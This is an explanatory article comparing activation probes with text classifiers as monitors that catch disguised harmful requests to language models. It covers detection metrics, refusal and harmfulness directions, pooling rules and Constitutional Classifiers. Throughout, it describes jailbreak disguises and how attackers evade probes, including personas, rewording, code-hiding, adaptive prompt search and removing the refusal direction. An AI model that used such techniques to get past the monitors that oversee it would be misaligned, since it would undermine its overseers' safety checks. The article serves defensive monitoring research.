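# Activation Monitors and Text Classifiers for Detecting Disguised Harmful Requests

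## What the two kinds of monitor read, and how detection is scored

Anthropic, Google and other companies train large language models such as Claude and Gemini to refuse requests for help with serious harm, like making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Users keep finding phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that still get a harmful answer. So companies also run monitors, separate programs that check conversations and raise an alarm when something looks harmful. Depending on the system, an alarm stops the answer, triggers a slower and better check, or goes to a human reviewer.

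The two main kinds of monitor are text classifiers and activation probes. A text classifier is a separate model that classifies the words of the conversation. An activation probe is usually a much smaller classifier that works from the numbers the language model computes internally while processing those words. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has put probes into public versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that runs a probe on everything and a text classifier on whatever the probe flags.

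Whether one design detects disguised requests better than the other depends a good deal on what counts as a disguise and how detection is scored.

### One request, and where each monitor reads it

When a user types a question, the guarded model (the one whose conversations the monitor checks) first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and adds its result to each token's vector, so the vector after layer 20 is the sum of the initial vector and the results of the first 20 layers. These vectors are the model's activations. In the models used by Tsatsos (2026) in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, each vector holds between 3,584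 and 5,120 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, picks one, and adds it to the text. It repeats this process to generate the rest of the response, and every new token has its own activations at every layer.

A probe can read anywhere in this grid of tokens and layers. Tsatsos averaged the activations of the last eight prompt tokens at a single layer. Kramár and colleagues used every prompt token at one middle layer. The Anthropic probe reads all layers at once and keeps reading while the model writes its response. When a probe reads many tokens, a pooling rule combines the readings into one score for the text.

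Text classifiers differ in which text they read. A prompt-only classifier reads the request and can act before the model has answered. A response-only classifier reads the answer without the request. An exchange classifier reads the response together with the prompt that led to it. Anthropic moved to exchange classifiers after attackers got models to answer using substitute words defined in the prompt, which made the response look harmless when read alone. Its version first checks the prompt alone, then checks the response in batches of tokens as the model generates it.

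A probe on the response's tokens is closer to a classifier that reads the whole exchange than to one that reads only the response, because the activations at those tokens also reflect the earlier text, including the prompt. A study that compares such a probe with a response-only classifier gives the probe more context, which makes the comparison less fair.

"Text classifier" also covers models of very different strength, so a probe that outperforms a weak one may not outperform a strong one. Tsatsos's best text baseline counts short runs of characters. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, used Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, two freely available language models built to label text as safe or unsafe. Anthropic fine-tunes a small Claude model for this task, and Kramár and colleagues prompt Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for harmful requests.

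Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, argues that a model's activations A carry no information about the label Y beyond what is already in the complete text O, or I(Y; A | O) = 0. A frozen model computes its activations from its input by a fixed procedure, so anyone with the model and the complete input, including any hidden instructions from the developer, could compute them again. A text classifier with no limits on its size or training could therefore always do at least as well as a probe if it read the same input. Any advantage a probe has must come from the limits of real classifiers, since a small classifier would have to repeat much of the processing that the guarded model has already done on the text.

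### The linear probe

The simplest probe, and still a common one, is a single line of arithmetic:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is an activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies each entry of h by the matching weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total z = w·h + b to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives about 0.88, and −3 gives about 0.05. One can read the score as the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is harmful.

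To train a probe, a developer collects labeled texts, runs the guarded model over them, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The guarded model stays frozen, so the probe doesn't change its answers. For a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a probe on one layer has 4,097 parameters to train. Some probes are larger. Those in *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) have 12.6 million parameters, which is still under 0.2% of the size of the model they read.

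Freezing the model also limits the probe to what the model already computes. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), the accuracy of linear probes for harmful requests ranged from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in later ones. The texts were the same at every layer, but the model had processed them further by the later layers.

Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it. A closely related idea is the harmfulness direction, along which harmful and harmless requests separate. Researchers usually estimate it by subtracting the average activation of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones. As Tsatsos points out, moving h at right angles to w doesn't change the probe's score. A space of 4,096 dimensions has many such directions, so a disguise can change an activation enormously and still trigger the alarm, provided the change is at right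 angles to w. However, an attacker only has to reduce one quantity, how far h lies along w, to get past the probe.

### Three meanings of "obfuscation"

Papers on monitors use "obfuscation" for at least three different things, and results about one are often weak evidence about the others.

*Surface obfuscation* changes the form of a text but keeps its meaning, for example by encoding a request, translating it, or padding it with irrelevant material. Anyone who can undo the change can recover the original request.

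*Recasting* puts the request into a different scenario or story, which changes its meaning in context as well as its form. There is no code to undo, and the harm lies in what a reader could do with the answer.

*Obfuscated activations* are activations that a monitor scores as harmless even though the behaviour it is meant to detect is present. Aremu and colleagues describe attackers who search for inputs that produce them. The text of these inputs may look like anything, even an openly harmful request.

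A person can recognise an encoded or recast text without knowing which monitor is in use. Activations count as obfuscated only relative to a particular monitor, and a different probe might flag the same ones. The categories can also overlap, since a story that disguises a request may happen to produce activations that the probe scores as harmless, even if its writer knew nothing about probes.

Kramár and colleagues tested two of these separately. They made one set by mechanically applying known jailbreaks, such as adding a suffix, to harmful cybersecurity prompts. For the other, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each prompt as a narrative. Because a rewrite can lose the harm, an automatic rater checked that the model's responses were still harmful. The probe they selected missed fewer attacks than Gemini 2.5 Flash did as a text classifier on the mechanical set, but about twice as many as Flash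 did on the narratives, a reversal that a single figure for "robustness to jailbreaks" would have hidden.

### Alarms, true and false

Most monitors give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a chosen threshold. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the monitor flags, and recall is the share of harmful texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either. A monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so recall is useful only when measured at a fixed false positive rate, usually 1% or less for monitors on public services.

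To see why the rate has to be so low, suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful and that a monitor has a recall of 90%.

| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| False alarms per true alarm | 111 | 11 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 0.9% | 8.3% |

Two monitors that are both "90% accurate on attacks" differ here by 9,000 interrupted or reviewed conversations. The bottom row is called precision. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write it as a function of π, the share of cases that are harmful:

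precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

Their own detectors read logs of the tools that AI agents use, not activations, but the arithmetic is the same for any monitor. One detector had a recall of 77% and a false positive rate of 19%. With attacks at 2% of cases, its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every true one. If attacks were half of all cases, the same two rates would give a precision of 80%. In the eleven published evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. Precision on test sets like these is almost useless for predicting precision on a service where one exchange in ten thousand is harmful. The F1 score, which combines precision with recall, has the same weakness.

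Anthropic's targets give an idea of the refusal rate a company will accept. Cunningham and colleagues set their classifiers' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the system scored conversations without acting on them and flagged 0.05%.

A false positive rate depends on the harmless texts used to measure it. Tsatsos trained probes on one public set of prompts and ran them on others at their default threshold. The probes flagged between 0% and 3% of ordinary instructions, but between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that sound dangerous. Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. When he set the threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in the first set, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a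 monitor was trained on and the data it is used on. Such a shift can move the whole range of scores even when the monitor still ranks texts fairly well.

A monitor that checks a conversation ten times has ten chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, Gao calculates a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of at least one false alarm in the conversation. Real checks of the same conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be anywhere from 5% to 50%. Readers therefore need to know whether a reported rate is per token, per message or per conversation.

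### AUROC, and what it leaves out

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A monitor that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) notes that AUROC does not depend on how many harmful and harmless texts the test contains, which makes it useful for comparing results across datasets.

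Because of that same property, AUROC doesn't reflect the problem of rare harm. The area covers all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, so rates below 1%, where a public service has to operate, can contribute at most 0.01 to it. A monitor that ranks every harmful text above 99% of harmless texts but below the remaining 1% has an AUROC of 0.99. Yet among the million exchanges above, about 10,000 harmless ones would outscore all 100 harmful ones, and the monitor would catch none of the harmful ones at any false positive rate under 1%.

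Real monitors come close to this. Aremu and colleagues tested monitors on harmful requests translated into various languages. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.92 for Qwen3Guard. But at a 1% false positive rate, which is the setting that matters, the probe missed 62% of the harmful responses and Qwen3Guard missed 39%. In one of Gao's tests, on detecting high-stakes conversations, a probe with an AUROC of 0.945 caught half of the positive cases at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%. In another, on detecting AI agents that carry out instructions planted by an attacker, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of 38 cases. This last comparison is a little unfair to the probe, because the AUROC was calculated on single attempts and the recall on groups of ten attempts at the same task.

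Some researchers have built measures that emphasize low false positive rates. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compute the area under the ROC curve between false positive rates of 0.1% and 10%. They put those rates on a logarithmic scale, so the step from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the step from 1% to 10%. Kramár and colleagues use a weighted average of error rates that weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The two scores can't be compared with each other or with a plain AUROC.

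Attack success rate (ASR) needs the most care because it has no settled definition. In studies without a monitor, it is normally the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. With a monitor, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic count an attack as successful if the answer is harmful and the monitor never flags it. Aremu and colleagues use ASR for the share of harmful responses that the monitor misses at a 1% false positive rate, which equals one minus recall. If 1,000 attempts yield 200 harmful answers and the monitor misses 100 of them, the ASR is 20%, 10% or 50% under these three definitions, respectively.

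### Static and adaptive tests

All of these figures depend heavily on where the attacks came from. A static test uses disguised texts that were not made to evade the monitor being tested. In an adaptive test, people or programs repeatedly try to evade that monitor and adjust their approach based on the results.

Aremu and colleagues formally define an attack as adaptive to a family of monitors if, while building it, the attacker queries some member of the family and uses the score or decision it returns. Under this definition, an attack refined for weeks using only the guarded model's refusals is not adaptive to the monitor. The narrative test set of Kramár and colleagues is called "adaptive red teaming", but it is a static test because Gemini wrote each narrative in one go with no feedback from any monitor.

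A static score estimates how often a monitor catches attacks like the ones in the collection, but attackers can try different ones. If a monitor catches 99% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and attempts that build on earlier failures may do better than independent ones. An attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it on other requests.

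Aremu and colleagues measured the difference with an automated search that evolves prompts over many generations. When the search aimed only at getting harmful answers, their probe missed 75% of the harmful responses at a 1% false positive rate. When the search also rewarded getting past a second probe, which the attacker had trained independently, the misses rose to 93%. For the two text classifiers, the search used a smaller Qwen guard as the stand-in, and misses fell slightly, from 90% to 85% for Llama Guard and from 88% to 79% for Qwen3Guard. This is weak evidence that text classifiers are harder to evade, because their miss rates were already very high and the smaller guard was probably a poorer copy of its target than one probe is of another. Both classifiers are also free to download, so a real attacker could practise on the exact model.

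Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report favourable results for probes, but the testers whose prompts they used had been attacking other Claude models and knew nothing about the new detectors. The researchers warn that probes could perform worse relative to separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is already manipulating.

The later Anthropic work includes both kinds of test. To compare single monitors, Cunningham and colleagues used a static set of about 7,000 exchanges that human testers had produced earlier. Testers then attacked the finished system live for an estimated 1,736 hours, making around 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, a method that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The live test provides far stronger evidence than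 the static set, but only about a probe and an exchange classifier working together, because testers never attacked the probe alone.

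## The case for reading activations

One reason for Anthropic to screen every conversation with a probe rather than a text classifier is that a probe needs far less computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on all 46 layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Gemma 3 4B, a small model of the kind a company might use as a text classifier, needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. The probe needs so few because the guarded model has already computed the activations to write its answer.

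The other reason to read activations is that they may expose disguised requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a dubious request sets off patterns in Claude's activations that amount to "this seems harmful" before Claude has formed a response. It argues that an attacker may be able to trick Claude into a bad answer but will find it much harder to control what happens inside the model.

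A model produces each token of its answer from its activations, so anything it uses to write the answer has to be in the activations first. Suppose a user translates a forbidden question into a language that a small text classifier handles badly. If the guarded model gives a correct and specific answer, it must have understood the question. The translation and the English original should then share some features in the model's activations, which a probe trained on English might detect. The same applies to a request rewritten as a story. An attacker could disguise the request so heavily that the model misunderstands it too, but the answer would then be useless. Cunningham and colleagues measured a milder drop in answer quality. Under two disguises that broke up the request and garbled the answer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise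 and 49% with the other.

Reading activations could still fail in several ways. The model may decode a disguise only while writing its response, too late for a probe that reads the prompt. The probe may have learned the typical wording of harmful requests instead of their meaning. An attacker may find inputs that lower the probe's score and still get the answer. The model may also understand a question well enough to answer it without representing it as harmful. The activations would then encode the subject of the request but not whether it is harmful, and many harmless requests share the same subjects.

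### Finding a direction

The standard estimate of a harmfulness direction, the difference of two averages, is:

d = (average h over harmful prompts) − (average h over harmless prompts)

If each activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for harmful prompts and (1, 1) for harmless ones, d would be (2, 0). A new prompt's score is d·h, so only the first number would affect it. The two averages score 6 and 2, and a natural threshold is 4, halfway between them. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts to estimate a direction like this and scaled it to length 1.

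The alternative is logistic regression, the usual method for fitting the linear probe described earlier. It minimizes a total error, and a text scored at p adds −log(p) to that total if it is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless. A harmful text therefore adds 0.11 if it is scored at 0.9 and 2.30 if it is scored at 0.1.

The difference of averages ignores how widely activations spread around each average. Logistic regression takes the spread into account and usually separates the training texts better, but with thousands of weights and only a few hundred texts, it can fit chance patterns in the sample. Both methods pick up anything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, including differences in style unrelated to harm.

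### From honesty to refusal

Zou and colleagues brought these ideas together in 2023 under the name representation engineering. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) summarizes their monitoring method as extracting directions for concepts such as honesty and utility, then tracking them as the model runs. Tillman and Mossing reproduced the procedure at OpenAI in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (2025). They put each text inside a prompt asking whether it contained, for example, violence, and stored the activation at the last token. They then computed the differences between the activations for pairs of texts and took the direction along which these differences varied most. The method uses labels only to determine which end of the direction corresponds to "violent".

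Asking the question makes the model assess the text for violence, whereas an ordinary probe relies on the model doing so unprompted. Tillman and Mossing found that probes trained with labels were more accurate when the prompt included the question, especially with little training data or when the test texts differed from the training texts. But the model has to process the text again with the question attached, which loses some of the efficiency that makes probes attractive.

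*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified a direction for refusal in the activations of chat models. The researchers ran the models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They calculated the difference between the average activations for the two sets at every layer and at each of the template tokens, the markers that a chat system adds after the user's text. They then picked the one of these directions that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

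The result held in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When the researchers removed the component of the activations along this direction, the models stopped refusing harmful instructions. When they added the direction to the activations for harmless instructions, the models refused those too. For example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

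These interventions show that the direction affects behaviour, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot show. But a direction that controls refusal is poorly suited to detecting jailbreaks. A jailbreak is by definition an input that the model fails to refuse, so a probe on the refusal direction is likely to give its lowest scores to the attacks that work. Arditi and colleagues found early signs of this in their study, where strings of characters designed to break refusal also suppressed the refusal direction.

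### Harmfulness without refusal

How well a monitor works depends a good deal on whether models represent harm separately from the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) concluded in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that they do. The researchers had noticed that models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request were missing, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. So they compared the activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

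At each place, Zhao and colleagues located two clusters of activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. At the end of the instruction, the model's mistakes grouped by harmfulness: harmful requests that it accepted lay closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused lay closer to the harmless one. At the end of the whole prompt, requests instead grouped by whether the model was about to refuse them.

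This doesn't quite prove the point, because the model might accept some harmful requests after changing its assessment of them between the two places. Adding a direction and counting refusals doesn't settle it either, since both the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction make a model refuse harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a user's request could cause harm. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the model answered "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". Their explanation is that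 the refusal direction makes the model produce words of refusal, whatever it has been asked.

A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on the forum LessWrong objected that "No" answers the question, so the refusal direction hadn't produced a refusal. The researchers replied that they named the direction for what it usually does, and that it may control the use of refusal wording more than the decision to decline. This concession is fair and doesn't weaken the harmfulness result.

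In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the refusal and harmfulness directions is only about 0.1. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so these two are about 84 degrees apart. Suppose a disguise moves an activation five units backward along the refusal direction and changes nothing else. If both directions have length 1, the refusal score falls by 5 but the harmfulness score falls by only 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A probe on the refusal direction may therefore stop flagging the request, while the score from a probe on the harmfulness direction barely changes.

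Some real disguises behave like this. Zhao and colleagues found low refusal scores across several kinds of jailbreak, but for some kinds the harmfulness scores stayed high. Training a model to accept harmful requests also left its harmfulness signal largely intact. They built a detector, Latent Guard, that checks which cluster a request's activation is closer to. It caught 75% of the requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. These prompts were all harmful, so the figures are recall, and the detectors' thresholds were not set to give the same false positive rate.

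Harmfulness directions differed more between categories of risk than refusal directions did. A probe trained on requests about weapons may therefore need more examples before it can detect requests about fraud.

### Disguises that lower the harm signal too

Other studies found the harmfulness signal less durable. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks lowered it by the end of the instruction in most of the models tested. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B, two early open models. Part of this drop may be a drop in refusal, because the study checked its harmfulness direction by showing that it could induce refusals. Zhao and colleagues later showed that the harmfulness and refusal directions can both do this.

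Chua and colleagues measured both signals directly, using one disguise from each of three types. The table gives their results for successful jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B at a late layer.

| Disguise | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the model a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewording the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
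| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

Only the persona disguise fits the optimistic case for activation monitoring, in which the refusal signal weakens but a harmfulness probe still works on the prompt. Rewording had the opposite effect, with a weak harmfulness signal and a high refusal signal. The model answered anyway, which is hard to explain if a single direction controls refusal. With code, a probe on either signal would have had little to detect until the response began.

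The recovery during the response helps probes that keep reading activations as the model writes, but it doesn't give them an advantage over every text classifier. An exchange classifier can also read openly harmful text once the model starts writing it, so the probe's advantage is largest when the response is disguised too.

The choice of layer also matters. In this model, the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincided around layer 12 and separated clearly only in the late layers, from about 20 to 28. A probe trained to detect harmfulness at layer 12 could therefore score a harmful request lower when the refusal signal weakens.

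*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) bears on the chemist problem, which is whether a model can give a harmful answer without representing it as harmful. The researchers removed the weights that a model relied on most to produce harmful answers. The model then produced far fewer of them, but it could still detect harmful requests, explain what was wrong with them and refuse them. Conversely, removing the weights behind refusal left harmful generation intact. Writing a harmful answer and judging a request therefore rely on at least partly separate abilities. This helps explain how a model can register harm and answer anyway, but it also means that a competent answer doesn't guarantee that the model registered any harm.

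### From token scores to one score

A linear probe on a 10,000-token conversation produces 10,000 scores, and a pooling rule has to combine them. The score at token t, before the sigmoid, is s(t) = w·h + b, and n is the number of tokens.

The mean weights every token equally:

score = (s(1) + s(2) + … + s(n)) / n

An exponential moving average keeps a running value that moves part of the way toward each new score. The final score is the highest value it reaches:

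E(t) = α·s(t) + (1 − α)·E(t − 1), with E(0) = 0

score = the largest E(t)

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues set α = 0.5, so the newest token's score makes up half of the running average, the previous token's a quarter, and so on. They averaged the scores after the sigmoid, while Kramár and colleagues averaged the raw scores.

Attention pooling learns which tokens to weight. A second list of learned numbers, q, gives each token a weight a(t), and the weights add up to 1:

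a(t) = exp(q·h(t)) / (exp(q·h(1)) + … + exp(q·h(n)))

score = a(1)·s(1) + … + a(n)·s(n)

Kramár and colleagues use the same principle, but they first pass each activation through a small neural network and then add up the results of several such weightings.

The maximum of rolling means averages the scores in every run of, say, ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average:

R(t) = (s(t − 9) + … + s(t)) / 10

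score = the largest R(t)

Suppose 50 adjacent tokens in a 10,000-token text are harmful and score +4, and the other 9,950 score −1. The mean is (50 × 4 − 9,950) / 10,000 = −0.975, close to the −1 of a harmless text. After the sigmoid it is 0.27, well below an alarm threshold of 0.5. The highest-scoring ten-token window lies entirely inside the harmful passage and scores +4, or 0.98 after the sigmoid.

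Attention falls in between. If it gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful passage has a total weight of 1,000 and the rest of the text has 9,950, and the score is still negative. The table compares the rules on this text, a shorter text with the same harmful passage, and a harmless text in which a single token scores +4 by accident.

| Pooling rule | 50 harmful tokens in 500 | 50 harmful tokens in 10,000 | One accidental +4 in 10,000 |
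|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.50 | −0.975 | −1.00 |
| Attention, 20 times the weight | 2.45 | −0.54 | −0.99 |
| Exponential moving average, α = 0.5 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| Maximum of ten-token means | 4.00 | 4.00 | −0.50 |

An attention probe can do very well on short training texts and still fail on long ones. A moving average can find the harmful passage in a text of any length. It also reacts to an accidental high score, though a ten-token window mostly smooths this out. Any rule that takes a maximum is more likely to raise a false alarm on a longer text.

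Real probes show the same pattern. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and tested them on long ones, most of them over 900,000 tokens. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the long attacks, and an attention probe missed 88%. A probe that used a moving average missed 2% but flagged 14% of harmless long prompts. The probe they selected takes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and keeps the highest. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1% of the harmless prompts. When a probe fails on padded requests, the cause may therefore be its pooling rule rather than the activations.

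### Judging a response while the model writes it

A probe can check a prompt by pooling activations over the finished text, but to stop a harmful answer partway through, it needs a sensible score at every token. It can compute that score from activations the model has already produced, while a separate classifier has to run its own network on the new text. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) also uses activations during generation, to look for reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success.

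The difficulty is that each training label covers a whole exchange, and a harmful exchange may open with several harmless paragraphs. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same paragraph, and only one turns harmful later. If every token counts equally, training pushes the probe to score the shared paragraph 1 in one case and 0 in the other. The best compromise is 0.5, although nothing in the paragraph is harmful.

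Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic changed the training in two ways. They replaced the score at each token with z(t), the average of the scores at that token and the 15 before it, so that one odd token has little effect. They also weighted the error at each position by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

weight(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / (sum of exp(z(j)/τ) over all positions j)

loss = sum over t of weight(t) × error(t)

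The error is the same logistic regression error as before, calculated from sigmoid(z(t)) and the label of the whole exchange. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how sharply the weights favour high scores.

In a harmful exchange, z might be −3 in the harmless opening and +4 in the harmful part. Each position in the harmful part then gets e^7, or about 1,100, times the weight of one in the opening, so the probe can keep scoring the opening as harmless with almost no effect on the total error. If the probe scores the entire exchange low, the weights still add up to 1, so the highest-scoring position counts most and training pushes its score up. In a harmless exchange, a stray stretch at +4 has a large error, about 4, and gets most of the weight. This large penalty suits a live monitor, where one false alarm can end the answer.

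On live text, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window because it only has to store one number. In tests on past jailbreaks, the smoothing and the weighting each reduced missed attacks, and using both reduced them most. The probe's training labels were scores from a text classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, so the probe learned partly to reproduce that classifier's judgments. This complicates the contrast between probes and text classifiers, although labels from the original synthetic data gave similar results.

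### The first comparisons with text classifiers

Early evidence favoured probes. A 2024 workshop paper, *Activation Monitoring*, found simple probes competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy, at low false positive rates and on new kinds of data. The probes held up better under attack, at every level of access the researchers gave the attacker. The paper also reported that the two kinds of monitor made uncorrelated errors, which was an early argument for using them together.

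The 2024 finding predates Anthropic's exchange classifiers and Aremu and colleagues' attacks on probes. It is a reason to take probes seriously, but it doesn't establish how they compare with the text classifiers that companies use now.

Tillman and Mossing's comparison is cleaner in one respect because they used the same model on both sides. They asked a version of GPT-4o directly whether a text contained harassment or violence, and they also trained probes on that model's activations. With enough labeled examples, the probes did substantially better than the model's own answers. This shows that activations can contain usable information that is missing from the model's answers to a direct question. The texts were ordinary moderation cases, though, so the result doesn't show whether the same is true of disguised requests.

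The later *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* did test attacks. Probes on activations from before the response separated harmful from harmless prompts with up to 99% accuracy, even where the model went on to comply. A detector that combined several layers stayed above 94% accuracy under attack and beat Llama Guard 3 across seven open models. Latent Guard also outperformed Llama Guard 3, so both results show probes beating the same 8-billion-parameter text classifier.

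## The case for reading text

Llama Guard 3 is a general-purpose model, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI build text classifiers for particular harms and adjust them when attackers get through. The case for text classifiers is based on specialized systems like these, and it depends largely on the classifier being a separate model.

### A separate model

Many jailbreaks work by changing the guarded model's internal state, for example by suppressing its refusal direction. A text classifier reads the text rather than that state, and it is a separate network with different weights and training. The attacker therefore needs a text that gets an answer from the guarded model and also gets a low score from the classifier.

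Separating the classifier from the guarded model can also help an attacker, who may find extra text that lowers the classifier's score but hardly affects the model. Text that lowers a probe's score has to change the activations that the model uses to write its answer.

A separate text classifier can also be moved from one model to another. A probe's weights are fitted to one model's activations. A new model usually arranges its activations differently, so the company has to collect new activations and retrain the probe. Close relatives can be an exception, since Tsatsos's probes carried over from base models to distilled ones. A text classifier takes only text as input, which every chat model produces. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cunningham and colleagues later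 guarded Claude Opus 4 with a classifier built from the same small model.

Many companies build their products on models such as Claude or Gemini through a remote connection. They never see the model's activations, so any monitor of their own has to read text. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak defences, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) distinguish monitors that need a model's internal state from monitors that work over a remote connection. A text classifier still runs when a company switches to a more capable model, but it may miss more harmful requests if the new model can understand disguises that the classifier can't.

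A text classifier can also take written instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that read a developer's policy together with a message or a full chat, reason about them in words, and give a verdict. The developer can change what counts as harmful by editing the policy, without retraining the model. A reviewer can read the reasoning, although OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that it may contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy. However, OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than one that reasons from a policy.

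### Training a classifier from a written list

Constitutional Classifiers combine a written policy with that kind of training. The policy, called a "constitution", lists permitted and forbidden content in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, forbidden content includes obtaining restricted chemicals, while permitted content includes explaining household chemicals and high-school chemistry.

Sharma and colleagues gave the list to a language model that had been trained to be helpful but not trained to refuse. The model wrote requests in every category, then both harmful and harmless answers to them, and another model removed any accidental refusals. The researchers then translated the examples, paraphrased them, and applied known jailbreak techniques such as encodings, sometimes combining several of these transformations. Each example keeps its label when it is transformed, so training directly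 teaches the classifier to recognise the same meaning in many forms. More transformations, more data, and larger models generally made the classifiers more robust.

Adding examples from the permitted side of the list improved robustness to attacks by over 40%, probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold without raising more false alarms.

The 2025 system had two classifiers. An input classifier read the prompt, and an output classifier read the response and updated its score at every token. The output classifier had the same training problem as a streaming probe, since one label covers a whole response that may begin harmlessly. Sharma and colleagues trained it on a score that changed over the course of training:

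score(t) = (1 − ω)·p(t) + ω·(the highest of p(1), …, p(t))

Here p(t) is the classifier's estimate, after token t, that the full response is harmful. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At first every token contributes separately, which keeps learning stable. Later only the highest estimate so far counts, as in live use, where one high estimate ends the response.

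The classifiers worked best when the researchers started from a model that had only learned to predict text. Starting from a finished chat model gave worse results, and the researchers suspect that safety training had taught it a different definition of harm from the one in the constitution. For example, it might treat all talk of explosives as harmful, when the constitution covers only chemical weapons. Developers can't choose a different starting model for a probe, because the probe has to read the activations of the chat model that the company runs.

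The first version was too strict for public use because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A revised version for chemical weapons cut the success rate of about 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It refused 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, a rise of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's 2025 post on the system. Later versions greatly reduced both the added cost and the refusals.

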